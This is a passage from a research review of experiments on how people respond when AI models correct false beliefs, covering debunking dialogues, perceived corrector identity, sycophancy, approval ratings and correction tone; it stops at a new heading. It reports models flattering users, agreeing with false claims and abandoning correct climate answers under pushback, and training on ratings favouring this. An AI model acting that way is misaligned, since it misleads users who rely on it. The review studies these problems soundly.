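An AI might persuade people because it seems neutral, because it is pleasant to talk to, or because it has good evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed these possible causes one at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, and the main versions came out like this:

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) | Participants who left early |
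|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original dialogue) | 10.9 | 3.5% |
| Told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 | 2.3% |
| Told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 | 1.4% |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 3.6% |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | 3.0% |
| Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 2.3% |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI told stories, used metaphors and asked participants to think of the people affected, such as the families of those who died on 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed sources, reasoning and alternative explanations at once, so it isn't clear which of them matters most.

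The results also suggest that the AI's charm doesn't explain why belief fell. The researchers had a language model score how much each conversation relied on rapport, such as finding common ground and acknowledging the participant's feelings. The version without evidence worked badly despite having as much rapport as the original, while the version that only informed people worked as well as the original with far less rapport. Belief fell further in conversations where the AI relied more on evidence and sources, but rapport made almost no difference.

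The warning and debate rows are the most relevant to hostility, because a message that openly tries to change your mind is supposed to provoke more reactance than one that doesn't. If that reactance had made people hold on to their beliefs, belief should have fallen less in these two versions, but it didn't detectably do so. However, the test couldn't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the whole effect, so openly trying to persuade could still have made the AI a few points less persuasive.

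A second experiment, with 903 participants and a newer model, compared the full dialogue with a single tailored message. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The single-message result makes the findings more relevant to everyday assistants, which usually correct a user in one answer rather than over three rounds.

To change a belief, the evidence has to answer the person's own reasons for it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the dialogue in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants discussed their conspiracy theory with an AI, read a list of 15 sourced facts about the event, or debated with the AI whether cats or dogs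 make better companions. Compared with the debate about pets, discussing the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk killing, while the list of facts lowered it by only about one point.

Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It relied more on asking questions and pointing out that an unanswered question isn't proof of a plot. Belief fell less than in the earlier studies, which fits the idea that evidence is the main reason these conversations reduce belief, although the participants and models also differed.

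### Looking for anger in the experiments

Participants could believe a claim less and still find the conversation unpleasant, but other results from the same experiments give some idea of how they reacted.

Leaving the conversation early is one possible sign of hostility. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, 38 of 1,328 people left, with no detectable difference between versions. In the second, 5.1 percent left the debunking dialogue, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. Some of those who left had received no message from the AI because of a technical fault. Excluding them, the figures are 3.7 and 1.0 percent. The conversations were about equally long, so about 3 more people in 100 may have left because the AI kept contradicting them.

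In the two studies of political violence, people left the debunking dialogue at different rates. After the Trump shooting, 32 people (about 8 percent) left it, while fewer than 2 percent left the debate about pets. After the Kirk killing, about 3 percent left the dialogue and about 2 percent left the debate about pets, so being contradicted seems to have driven away almost nobody. Those who left the Trump study trusted AI slightly more than those who stayed, so they probably did not leave because they disliked AI.

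Leaving is a poor measure of anger. People leave online surveys because they are bored or interrupted, and even someone who is very annoyed may stay and type short answers to avoid losing their payment.

Participants' own words are more informative. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to explain why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them, and had a language model check each explanation for 15 features, including whether the writer seemed angry or upset. Their summary of what unpersuaded participants wrote describes complaints about missing sources, repetition, coldness and bias towards an "official story", but not anger. A few people objected to the AI itself, including one who had "zero trust in AI" and expected it to kill us all.

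This is only mild evidence that anger was uncommon, because the question was about persuasion, and someone who found the AI insufferable and its arguments weak might mention only the arguments. In their explanations, 15 percent of the participants whose belief fell criticised the AI in some way, so criticism and belief change can go together. The criticism was more common among those whose belief had fallen only a little.

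The Kirk study also measured hostility, but toward political opponents rather than the AI. Participants rated, for example, whether it is ever acceptable to harass an ordinary supporter of the other party online until they feel frightened. Average support for violence and intimidation was 12.1 out of 100 after the debunking dialogue and 12.0 after the debate about pets. Because support was already so low, the researchers could easily have missed a decrease, but they had a good chance of detecting a large increase. The AI contradicted people about a political killing days after it happened, and this evidently didn't make them much more hostile to their opponents.

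### Telling people that the corrector is human

If people resent human correctors more than they resent machines, the same arguments should work less well when they seem to come from a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Everyone talked to the same AI model for two rounds, but the researchers told some participants it was an AI and others it was an expert. About half the participants defended a conspiracy theory, and the rest defended another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one.

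The label made no significant difference. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. The researchers never said outright that the expert was human, but 45 percent of that group later described the expert in terms that showed they thought it was. Another 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

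An AI's success at correcting people therefore doesn't seem to depend on avoiding the hostility a human would face. The AI may still face less hostility, but Boissin and colleagues compared participants' beliefs, not their feelings toward the corrector. If one participant found the expert arrogant and another found the AI agreeable, but both lowered their confidence by 10 points, the researchers would record the same result for both.

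The dropout figures hint slightly at reluctance. In the expert group, 47.5 percent didn't finish, compared with 42.7 percent in the AI group. But the participants came from a supplier whose respondents tend to be inattentive, and since nearly half of each group dropped out, most of them probably left for reasons unrelated to the corrector.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, measured how the corrector made people feel. They recruited people in the US and the UK with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, who then argued with the corrector about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. The corrector was always an AI model, but some participants thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The AI tried to make a decision for me", which measure how much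 they felt their freedom was threatened. They also rated threats to their self-image and how neutral the corrector seemed.

In Ballot and colleagues' final sample of 554, belief fell by 7 points with the supposed AI and by 13 with the supposed human. People felt that the AI threatened their freedom and self-image slightly more than the human did (about a quarter of a standard deviation each). They also thought it was less neutral, a difference about twice as large. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI to seem less threatening and to be more persuasive. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for part of the gap in persuasion, but the felt threat to freedom did not clearly do so.

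There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, roughly a third of the group that had been told so. Those who remained may have been more trusting, and so easier to persuade. They may also have been patient with someone who was supposedly learning how to discuss difficult topics. Finally, a second model had rewritten the messages to sound human, which also made them less polite, and that style may have seemed odd from a supposed AI. The researchers think this last explanation is unlikely, because Boissin and colleagues also varied the AI's tone and found no such interaction.

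The two experiments also differ in topic and date. People may care more about who advises them when the subject is their health, and Ballot and colleagues suspect that the public has become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either by repeating the same experiment on different topics or in different years.

Neither result suggests that people take correction better from a machine. Boissin and colleagues found that the AI was no better at changing beliefs, while Ballot and colleagues found that it was worse at changing them and made people feel more threatened. Feeling that one's freedom is threatened falls short of anger or abuse, but it is the best evidence so far on how people feel when an AI refutes them in private. If people who call on Grok really do receive fewer insults on X, the reason may be specific to public arguments,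 such as the lack of an opponent to humiliate.

### Chatbots that seem to take sides

People who see an assistant as a political opponent have a reason to resent its corrections. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot, each with a matching persona and news outlets. The 705 participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated them again. In one experiment, participants used both chatbots. In the other, they chose one, and 89 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot while 64 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

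When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about 0.8 points. The drop did not detectably depend on how far participants thought the chatbot's politics were from their own. This perceived distance mattered a little for true headlines, where a politically distant chatbot was less successful at persuading people to trust a headline that was also distant from their politics.

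The chatbots' wrong verdicts also changed people's trust in headlines. Trust in true headlines fell by about one point when a chatbot called them false, slightly more than it had fallen for the false headlines. Trust in false headlines that a chatbot called true rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. People also respond to what merely looks like good evidence, which complicates the optimistic reading of *Just the Facts* that they give up false beliefs because they recognise good evidence.

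People often don't know when a correction is wrong, so they don't get angry at it. They are more likely to notice when the AI contradicts something they know well. In 34 conversations in the Kirk study, the AI insisted that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered, even though the users had been reading about his murder for a week. If any of them got angry, it would be unfair to call that hostility to being corrected.

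Participants in the study by He and colleagues had little at stake, since the researchers chose the headlines. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT instead challenged economic misconceptions that the 2,144 American participants already held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest version included a picture of OpenAI's founder, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party.

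Without any warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When participants had just read the strongest warning, which said that the corrector was working for the other side, agreement still fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined what people typed. They had a language model compare thousands of pairs of transcripts and judge which participant in each pair was more argumentative and, separately, which was more dismissive. People who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but weren't clearly more dismissive. They were also somewhat less willing to have another such conversation. The transcript comparisons measure behaviour towards the AI much more directly than belief ratings do. They suggest that suspicious users argue back, which may help them hold on to the misconception.

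The two studies differ on how much a chatbot's politics matter, but their methods also differed. He and colleagues showed participants a list of outlets and let them draw their own conclusions, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison told them outright that the AI was biased against their party. People may also be less bothered by a biased chatbot when it checks a headline than when it contradicts them personally. An assistant's reputation could therefore affect users' reactions to a correction more than any slant they would notice themselves.

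### Corrections that nobody asked for

The participants in all these experiments were volunteers, and in most cases the researchers paid them. Their situation differs from that of the user who only wanted some brain exercises. The difference is largest in He and colleagues' study, where participants had to question the chatbot about each headline before they could continue.

The debunking dialogues are less clear-cut. Participants agreed to a conversation, but in the original version nobody told them that the AI would argue with them. The instructions described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental" and said the purpose was to see how humans and AI discuss complicated topics. Participants had also signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories. The refutation must have surprised many of them.

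*Just the Facts* allows a partial test of whether people react worse to unexpected corrections, because only some participants were warned that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by similar amounts in the warned and unwarned groups, and almost equal shares left early (3.6 and 3.5 percent). But the warned participants only expected a correction; they hadn't requested one. Both groups had also just spent several minutes explaining their theory at a researcher's request, so it was natural for the AI to reply to it.

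Unlike participants in the debunking experiments, a user may have a task to finish. Suppose a teacher asks an assistant for a classroom poster about the unused 90 percent of the brain. The assistant's correction means the poster will take longer or need a different topic. The teacher could accept the facts at once and still be irritated about the lost time. The experiments therefore leave out what may be the most common reason for being annoyed by an unrequested correction.

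People in experiments may also behave better than people at home, because they know researchers will read what they type and they want to get paid. The teacher can swear at the assistant and close the window without losing anything. But the teacher probably uses the assistant because it is helpful, and may forgive an unwelcome correction more readily than a participant would forgive one from a chatbot they will never use again.

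The results also depend on who takes part. Costello and colleagues call it "a substantial challenge" to get people to discuss conspiracy theories with an AI, and the most committed believers may never sign up for an online study. Ballot and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had used chatbots before. People who refuse to use chatbots could react much more angrily to a correction, but they are also unlikely to receive one from an assistant.

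Most unrequested corrections are shorter than a debunking dialogue. The teacher would probably get a sentence or two about brain scans, not three rounds of argument from a model instructed to win. The closest equivalent in *Just the Facts* is the single message, which accounted for most of the change in belief. Only 3 of the 367 people who received it left before the end.

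## The case that users withdraw approval instead of getting angry

People rarely insult chatbots, and few participants quit when an AI refuted their beliefs, but those who stayed may still have disliked it. The user who asked for brain exercises could thank the assistant for the correction and still not come back. Several experiments suggest that people rate an assistant lower when it disagrees with them. The drop is usually modest, and most of the experiments concern opinions or personal quarrels rather than false claims.

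### Forms of sycophancy

Sycophancy means putting agreement and flattery ahead of accuracy. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) distinguishes sycophancy about opinions, such as siding with whatever political views the user expresses, from sycophancy about facts, where a model endorses a false claim it would otherwise have rejected.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish active sycophancy, agreeing with the user, from passive sycophancy, withholding a challenge. An assistant is actively sycophantic if it confirms the brain myth, and passively sycophantic if it supplies the exercises without mentioning that the whole brain is already in use. Users rarely complain about a correction they never received, so passive sycophancy is harder to detect and is the more likely result if users penalise corrections.

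Models also flatter users about their conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models on average told them they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

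### A more accurate assistant with lower ratings

Respondents to an international survey of what people expect from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites that survey and then examines how people rate an assistant that puts accuracy first.

The study used four assistants, all built from GPT-5.4-mini with different standing instructions. The "objective" assistant was told to stay respectful, judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The "soft-sycophantic" one was told to put support first and criticise very gently. The "hard-sycophantic" one was told to agree even when that made its answers less accurate, and to move towards the user's view if they pushed back. The default assistant had no special instructions.

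Naveed and Fain first ran all four through standard tests, with no human users involved:

| Assistant | Correct on general-knowledge questions | Correct after repeated pressure to accept another answer | Accepted the user's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% |

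The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so accuracy can only be compared within a column. The instructions hardly affected how much the model could answer, but they greatly affected whether it kept its answer. The hard-sycophantic assistant changed its answer on 86 percent of the 3,160 pressure questions within the first two turns.

The last column is the closest match to the request for brain exercises, which assumes the myth is true. The default assistant went along with users' assumptions about half the time, but the prompts in that test concerned personal advice and subjective statements, not science.

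Two hundred Americans then each used one of the assistants to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated the objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the hard-sycophantic one 4.47. The default assistant had the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective one) and trust (4.26 against 3.73).

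In these results, participants seem to have approved less of the objective assistant without becoming hostile to it. All three of its averages were still above the midpoint of the scale, so participants found it fairly respectful, though less so than the others. They also exchanged about as many messages with it as with the default assistant (3.57 per discussion, compared with 3.38). They changed their opinion ratings about equally often with every assistant, in roughly 37 percent of discussions.

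Participants' confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6 percent of discussions with the default. The overall difference among the four assistants narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. Losing confidence is unpleasant, which could explain some of the lower ratings.

The study's weak point is that Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The objective assistant kept its correct answers in an automated test, and people rated it lower after a chat about plastic bags. No participant watched it defend a correct answer, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated it for doing so, a limitation Naveed and Fain acknowledge.

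In the second experiment, 198 participants did a more practical task. They wrote two emails, one complaining that a shop had sent the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from an assistant. People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words to their drafts, while those who used the default added about 9, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality when graded by a model. If blunter feedback doesn't visibly improve the work, users have little reason to forgive the bluntness. But the approval ratings come from the policy discussions, so they don't show whether anyone resented criticism of their email.

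### Willingness to come back

A company may care more about whether users return to an assistant than whether they found it respectful. Cheng and colleagues asked about returning in two experiments. In the first, 804 people read one of four Reddit conflicts and imagined being the poster, whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. Some then read a GPT-4o reply that sided with the poster, while others read a reply in the same style that said the poster was in the wrong. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds.

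In both, people who got the sycophantic AI said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality. The version published in *Science* under the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and again reports that participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

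Participants described the sycophantic AI with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the non-sycophantic one, so they didn't think they were choosing flattery over honesty. A user who prefers an agreeable assistant may sincerely believe it is more accurate.

The live experiment probably exaggerates the penalty for disagreement, because the researchers told the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Anyone might hesitate to return to an assistant that condemned them for eight rounds. The first experiment is less open to this objection because its critical replies followed what human readers had said, but its participants only imagined the conflict.

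*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral assistant. In the last of its five studies, 500 people described a personal situation and had three short conversations about it with unlabelled assistants. One assistant agreed with them, one stayed impartial and one questioned their views. All three had the same instructions on tone, so rudeness is less likely to explain the result.

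When the researchers asked participants which of the three assistants they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Random choice would have given each assistant a third. The researchers' test statistic implies that the other two got 25 and about 20 percent.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to value its objectivity. So a sizeable minority wants an assistant that argues, or at least doesn't take sides, and a company that looks only at the majority's choice won't design for that minority.

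People can prefer one assistant without abandoning another. In a longer study by the same team, participants held 12 conversations over three weeks with an assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. They consistently found the sycophantic one more helpful and understanding. Yet 84.3 percent of people finished all 12 sessions, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly by assistant. The bonus of up to $10 for finishing would keep many people talking to a chatbot they disliked. Still, dropout is one of the few behavioural measures available, and it gives no sign that people abandon an assistant that challenges them.

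### When the user is simply wrong

Users who prefer agreement about the four-day week, or about a quarrel with a sister, may not prefer it when their claim is false. Nobody can look up the answer to a policy question such as whether governments should ban plastic bags. In a family quarrel, the assistant has heard only one side, so a user whose view it disputes may reasonably think it overstepped. A user who believes the brain myth has less reason to complain, because the assistant is right and can show why.

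In Carro's experiment with factual questions, people preferred the assistant that would contradict them. One hundred people answered three questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. For each question, they gave a first answer and then a final one. In between, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said.

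Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version. That makes sense, because a chatbot that endorses every guess can't help someone who doesn't know when Napoleon died.

However, Carro calls the chatbot's agreement "highly exaggerated", and many participants realised something was odd. Carro also excluded 70 participants (41 percent), either for not following instructions or because the agreeable chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. These exclusions removed the more realistic cases, in which a chatbot flatters the user on one question and corrects them on the next.

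The evidence is mixed for Carro's conclusion that people distrusted the sycophantic chatbot whether or not they could check its answers. Of the 16 people who never learned the correct answers and kept following the chatbot throughout, 15 said it was neither reliable nor accurate. But scores on the trust questionnaire fell significantly only among people who had seen the correct answers.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the flattery was harder to spot. Novices debugged machine-learning programs with an AI's help. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did badly. Most did not notice the sycophancy, so they had no reason to hold it against the assistant.

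People do punish mistakes they know about. Carro cites three earlier studies in which wrong answers reduced people's trust in AI. In one of them, trust recovered very slowly.

A track record of errors has a similar effect on approval, but less effect on what people believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and a helpful one 4.1. They also liked the unhelpful one less and had a good idea of how often it was wrong, but it still persuaded them on the final question 61 percent of the time, significantly more than chance.

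All this evidence favours accurate assistants, but it depends on users recognising who is right. Someone who is sure of a false belief will see a correct answer as a mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) has some evidence on this. Participants estimated the probability of an uncertain outcome, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. When the AI contradicted people who were at least 90 percent sure and they barely changed their estimate, they adjusted their estimate on the next task in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 22.0 percent otherwise.

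This is only a correlation in the raw data. It could reflect the quiet withdrawal that would worry a developer, in which a user dismisses one correction and then pays less attention to the next answer. But people who dismiss advice once probably tend to dismiss advice in general, and the users' firm beliefs may often have been right.

The preference for agreement therefore seems to carry over to facts mainly when users feel certain and can't easily check. A user who asks "is it true that we only use 10 percent of our brains?" resembles Carro's participants, who wanted an answer and had little attachment to their guess. A teacher who is halfway through making a poster based on that claim is more like the people defending their opinions.

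None of these experiments ran the obvious test, which is to compare how people rate an assistant that corrects, ignores or endorses their false belief, both immediately and after they learn the truth.

### How ratings could train corrections away

Mild displeasure matters to developers because ratings can feed into training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, it works roughly like this:

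1. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgments.
3. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so a small but consistent dislike of corrections can be enough to produce a sycophantic assistant, even if nobody involved wants one. Ryu and colleagues describe sycophancy as a byproduct of this kind of training. Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence that people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful.

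How strong the pressure is depends on when users discover that an agreeable answer was wrong. Suppose that agreeing with a false claim earns 0.6 rating points more than correcting it if the user never learns the truth, and 1.8 points less if the user learns it before giving a rating. If p is the share of users who find out in time, agreeing earns the higher average rating whenever

0.6 × (1 − p) > 1.8 × p

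which means whenever p is below 0.25. The 0.6 is close to the gap in satisfaction that Naveed and Fain found, but the 1.8 is made up, so the threshold of a quarter is only an illustration. But the logic holds for other numbers. A programmer whose code still crashes learns within a minute that the assistant was wrong, whereas someone who believes the brain myth may never find out. Ratings should therefore protect corrections about code far better than corrections about brains.

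OpenAI has described a case in which user ratings seem to have had this effect. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

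Cheng and colleagues also argue that developers have little commercial incentive to reduce sycophancy if it brings users back. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on ratings or following any company's decisions. Companies also have reasons to avoid sycophancy, since customers who lose money on a flattering answer may leave for good.

Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that user ratings would do more to keep a model at its current level of sycophancy than to increase it. Participants rated the sycophantic assistants no higher than the default one, so a developer seeking better ratings would gain nothing by making the default more flattering. But the developer would lose approval by switching to the objective assistant, even though it kept 81.9 percent of its answers correct under pressure, compared with 59.6 percent for the default.

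### Correct answers that models gave up

Current models often abandon correct answers when a user objects. UNESCO and University College London tested this for a report on climate information that they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The models were about 90 percent accurate on climate questions in English, according to Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026). The researchers then challenged 15 models on their correct answers. The challenges began with simple disagreement and went on to claims of expertise and made-up evidence, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

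Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that all 15 models gave way on some answers when users pushed back. Some even agreed that something other than carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Under sustained pressure, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement. If the whole fall in accuracy came from models changing their answers after a disagreement, a user who merely typed "I don't think that's right" would have overturned about a quarter of all the answers. That is a lot for a user who has offered no evidence.

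An objection is some evidence of an error, because users are sometimes right. Suppose an assistant gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and users object to 90 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. An objection then lowers the chance that the answer was right from 90 percent to 60 percent (90 of 150). The assistant should recheck its answer, but not reverse it because of the objection alone.

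In the climate tests, every challenged answer was correct, so every reversal was an error. In ordinary use, some reversals fix mistakes, and a model that never changed its answers would irritate users and leave its mistakes uncorrected. A fuller test would compare how often a model abandons correct and incorrect answers when challenged.

Assistants also gave in far more often when Naveed and Fain's simulated users kept arguing for another answer than when they only questioned the one given. With questioning alone, the hard-sycophantic assistant made an incorrect change in 15.4 percent of cases and the objective one in 4.2 percent.

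These tests used scripted challenges, and nobody rated the replies, so they can't show that models back down because users reward it. They do show how a false claim could go uncorrected without the user getting angry. A user who answers the correction about the brain with "no, I'm pretty sure it's 90 percent" may get an apology and the exercises.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published guidelines call for different behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has included a rule against sycophancy since 2025. Under this rule, the assistant may acknowledge why a user holds a view but shouldn't change its position just to agree with them. The first version, from 2024, included an example in which a user insists that the Earth is flat. In the recommended reply, the assistant states the scientific consensus and adds that it isn't there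 to persuade anyone. If the user then demands its full support, it politely agrees to disagree.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic likewise asks the model to be tactful without being dishonest. Neither company asks its model to win the argument. Under both sets of guidelines, an assistant correcting the brain myth should say that no part of the brain is idle, explain why if that helps, and leave the user free to disbelieve it.

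That is close to the instructions Naveed and Fain gave their objective assistant, which people rated lowest for respect and satisfaction. A developer that follows its own guidelines may therefore have to accept somewhat lower ratings, or give accuracy a separate weight in training so that training doesn't depend on ratings alone. How much approval it would lose is uncertain, because the objective assistant differed from the others in warmth, tone and readiness to disagree, and Naveed and Fain could not tell which of these differences lowered its ratings.

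## How the wording of a correction changes the reaction

If the "objective" assistant lost approval because of its tone rather than its disagreement, a developer could regain that approval by rewording the corrections. Experiments on wording seem to conflict. A blunt chatbot that told people how to behave made them angrier and persuaded them less than a polite one did, but studies of factual corrections have mostly found that tone has little effect on what people believe.

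### Three ways to tell someone not to buy a television

Cox and colleagues had 158 Americans talk to a chatbot that corrected what they were planning to do. Each participant read two scenarios and imagined being the person in them. In one, the person has high blood pressure and has decided to eat better, but now intends to have a large fast-food meal. The participant typed in the plan, and GPT-4o answered in one of three styles:

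- Direct: the chatbot just gave an order, for example to save money instead of buying a larger television.
- Polite: the chatbot offered an alternative that the user might consider, sometimes after saying that it respected their choice.
- Hesitant: the chatbot let a criticism slip and then corrected itself, as in "splurging on a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase".

Participants then used seven-point scales to answer the usual reactance questions about anger and threats to their freedom, such as whether the message had tried to manipulate or pressure them. They also rated how persuasive, effective, convincing and compelling the message was.

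| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The direct and polite styles differed by 0.70 standard deviations on anger, 0.77 on threat to freedom and 0.81 on persuasiveness. The 0.70 gap means that a randomly chosen person who got the direct message would be angrier than a randomly chosen person who got the polite one about 69 percent of the time. But the direct group's anger score of 2.45 was well below the midpoint of the scale, so even the direct chatbot didn't make the typical participant angry.

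The analysis appears to treat each participant's two sets of ratings as if they came from two people, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The differences between the direct and polite styles are large enough that they would still appear in a stricter analysis, but the hesitant style's smaller advantage over the direct style in persuasiveness might not.

Participants also described in their own words how the message had affected their plans. After polite messages, 33 percent of answers described a change of plan, compared with 11 percent after direct ones. One person who got a direct message wanted to keep watching television out of spite, "even though I knew it was correct", so measuring only belief would have made that message look successful.

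Some participants, however, called the polite chatbot "bland" or "generic", and one expected to forget what it had said. A few found it patronising. The evidence of boredom comes mainly from these comments, and the conversations were short, so we can't tell whether bored users would eventually stop listening.

These results don't transfer easily to an assistant that corrects a belief, because the chatbot corrected choices in imagined scenarios and nobody learned that something they believed was false. The person in the blood-pressure scenario, for example, had already accepted that salty food was a bad idea.

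The researchers also told the direct chatbot that it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two were free to give them and sometimes did. Part of the apparent benefit of politeness may therefore come from the explanations. Cox and colleagues point out that participants commented more on the style of the messages than on their content, but someone who gets an order without a reason may well call it "rude" rather than "unexplained".

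### Tone in factual corrections

Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, tested the wording of corrections on people willing to share false headlines. They asked 2,228 Americans whether they would share each of up to 28 headlines from social media, half of them false. The 1,589 who agreed to share a false one then imagined getting a public comment from a stranger.

The comment began either "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true" or "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true". It then linked to a Snopes fact-check. Some versions included only Snopes's verdict that the headline was false, while others added that it came from a website that makes up stories.

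People found the hedged comments more polite and less aggressive, and they thought slightly better of the person who wrote them. But hedging had no detectable effect on whether they would reply, whether their replies accepted or resisted the correction, or how much less accurate they now thought the headline was. On average, participants thought the headline was a little less accurate than before, rating the change 3.54 on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much less accurate.

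Martel and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to rule out some effect of tone. Their test of explanations was also weak, because the longer correction gave the origin of the headline but no evidence about the claim itself, and participants found it no more informative than the short one.

Corrections seem to persuade bystanders even when they are insulting. *Do the right thing* (Bode, Vraga and Tully, 2020) showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed in which someone claimed that pasteurising milk kills its nutrients. Some participants also saw two replies correcting the claim, which were neutral, sympathetic ("I know it can be super confusing") or insulting ("idiots like you"). All three kinds reduced belief in the claim about equally. The insults also made the original tweet seem ruder, though its text was the same for everyone.

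Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, found much the same in four experiments with 3,226 Americans. Participants read an argument about a vaccine or genetically modified food, in which the defender of the science was either neutral or hostile. Most effects of hostility on attitudes and intentions were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, and a hostile rebuttal was still better than none. But participants consistently saw hostile messages as less competent.

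In their Community Notes study, Chuai and colleagues similarly found that the sentiment and emotion in a note mostly didn't alter its effect on the replies. The notes may have varied little in tone, since a note has to satisfy raters with opposing views, and openly insulting notes presumably rarely do. The anger was also directed at the post's author, so there is no obvious reason why a politer note would reduce it.

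Most of this evidence comes from people who watched somebody else get corrected. A bystander who reads "idiots like you" can accept the correction about milk without feeling insulted. Only Martel and colleagues tested people who had chosen to share the claim themselves, and the harshest correction they used was fairly mild. So there is good evidence that rudeness barely affects what bystanders believe, but much less evidence about how it affects the person being corrected.

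### Why tone might matter more for advice

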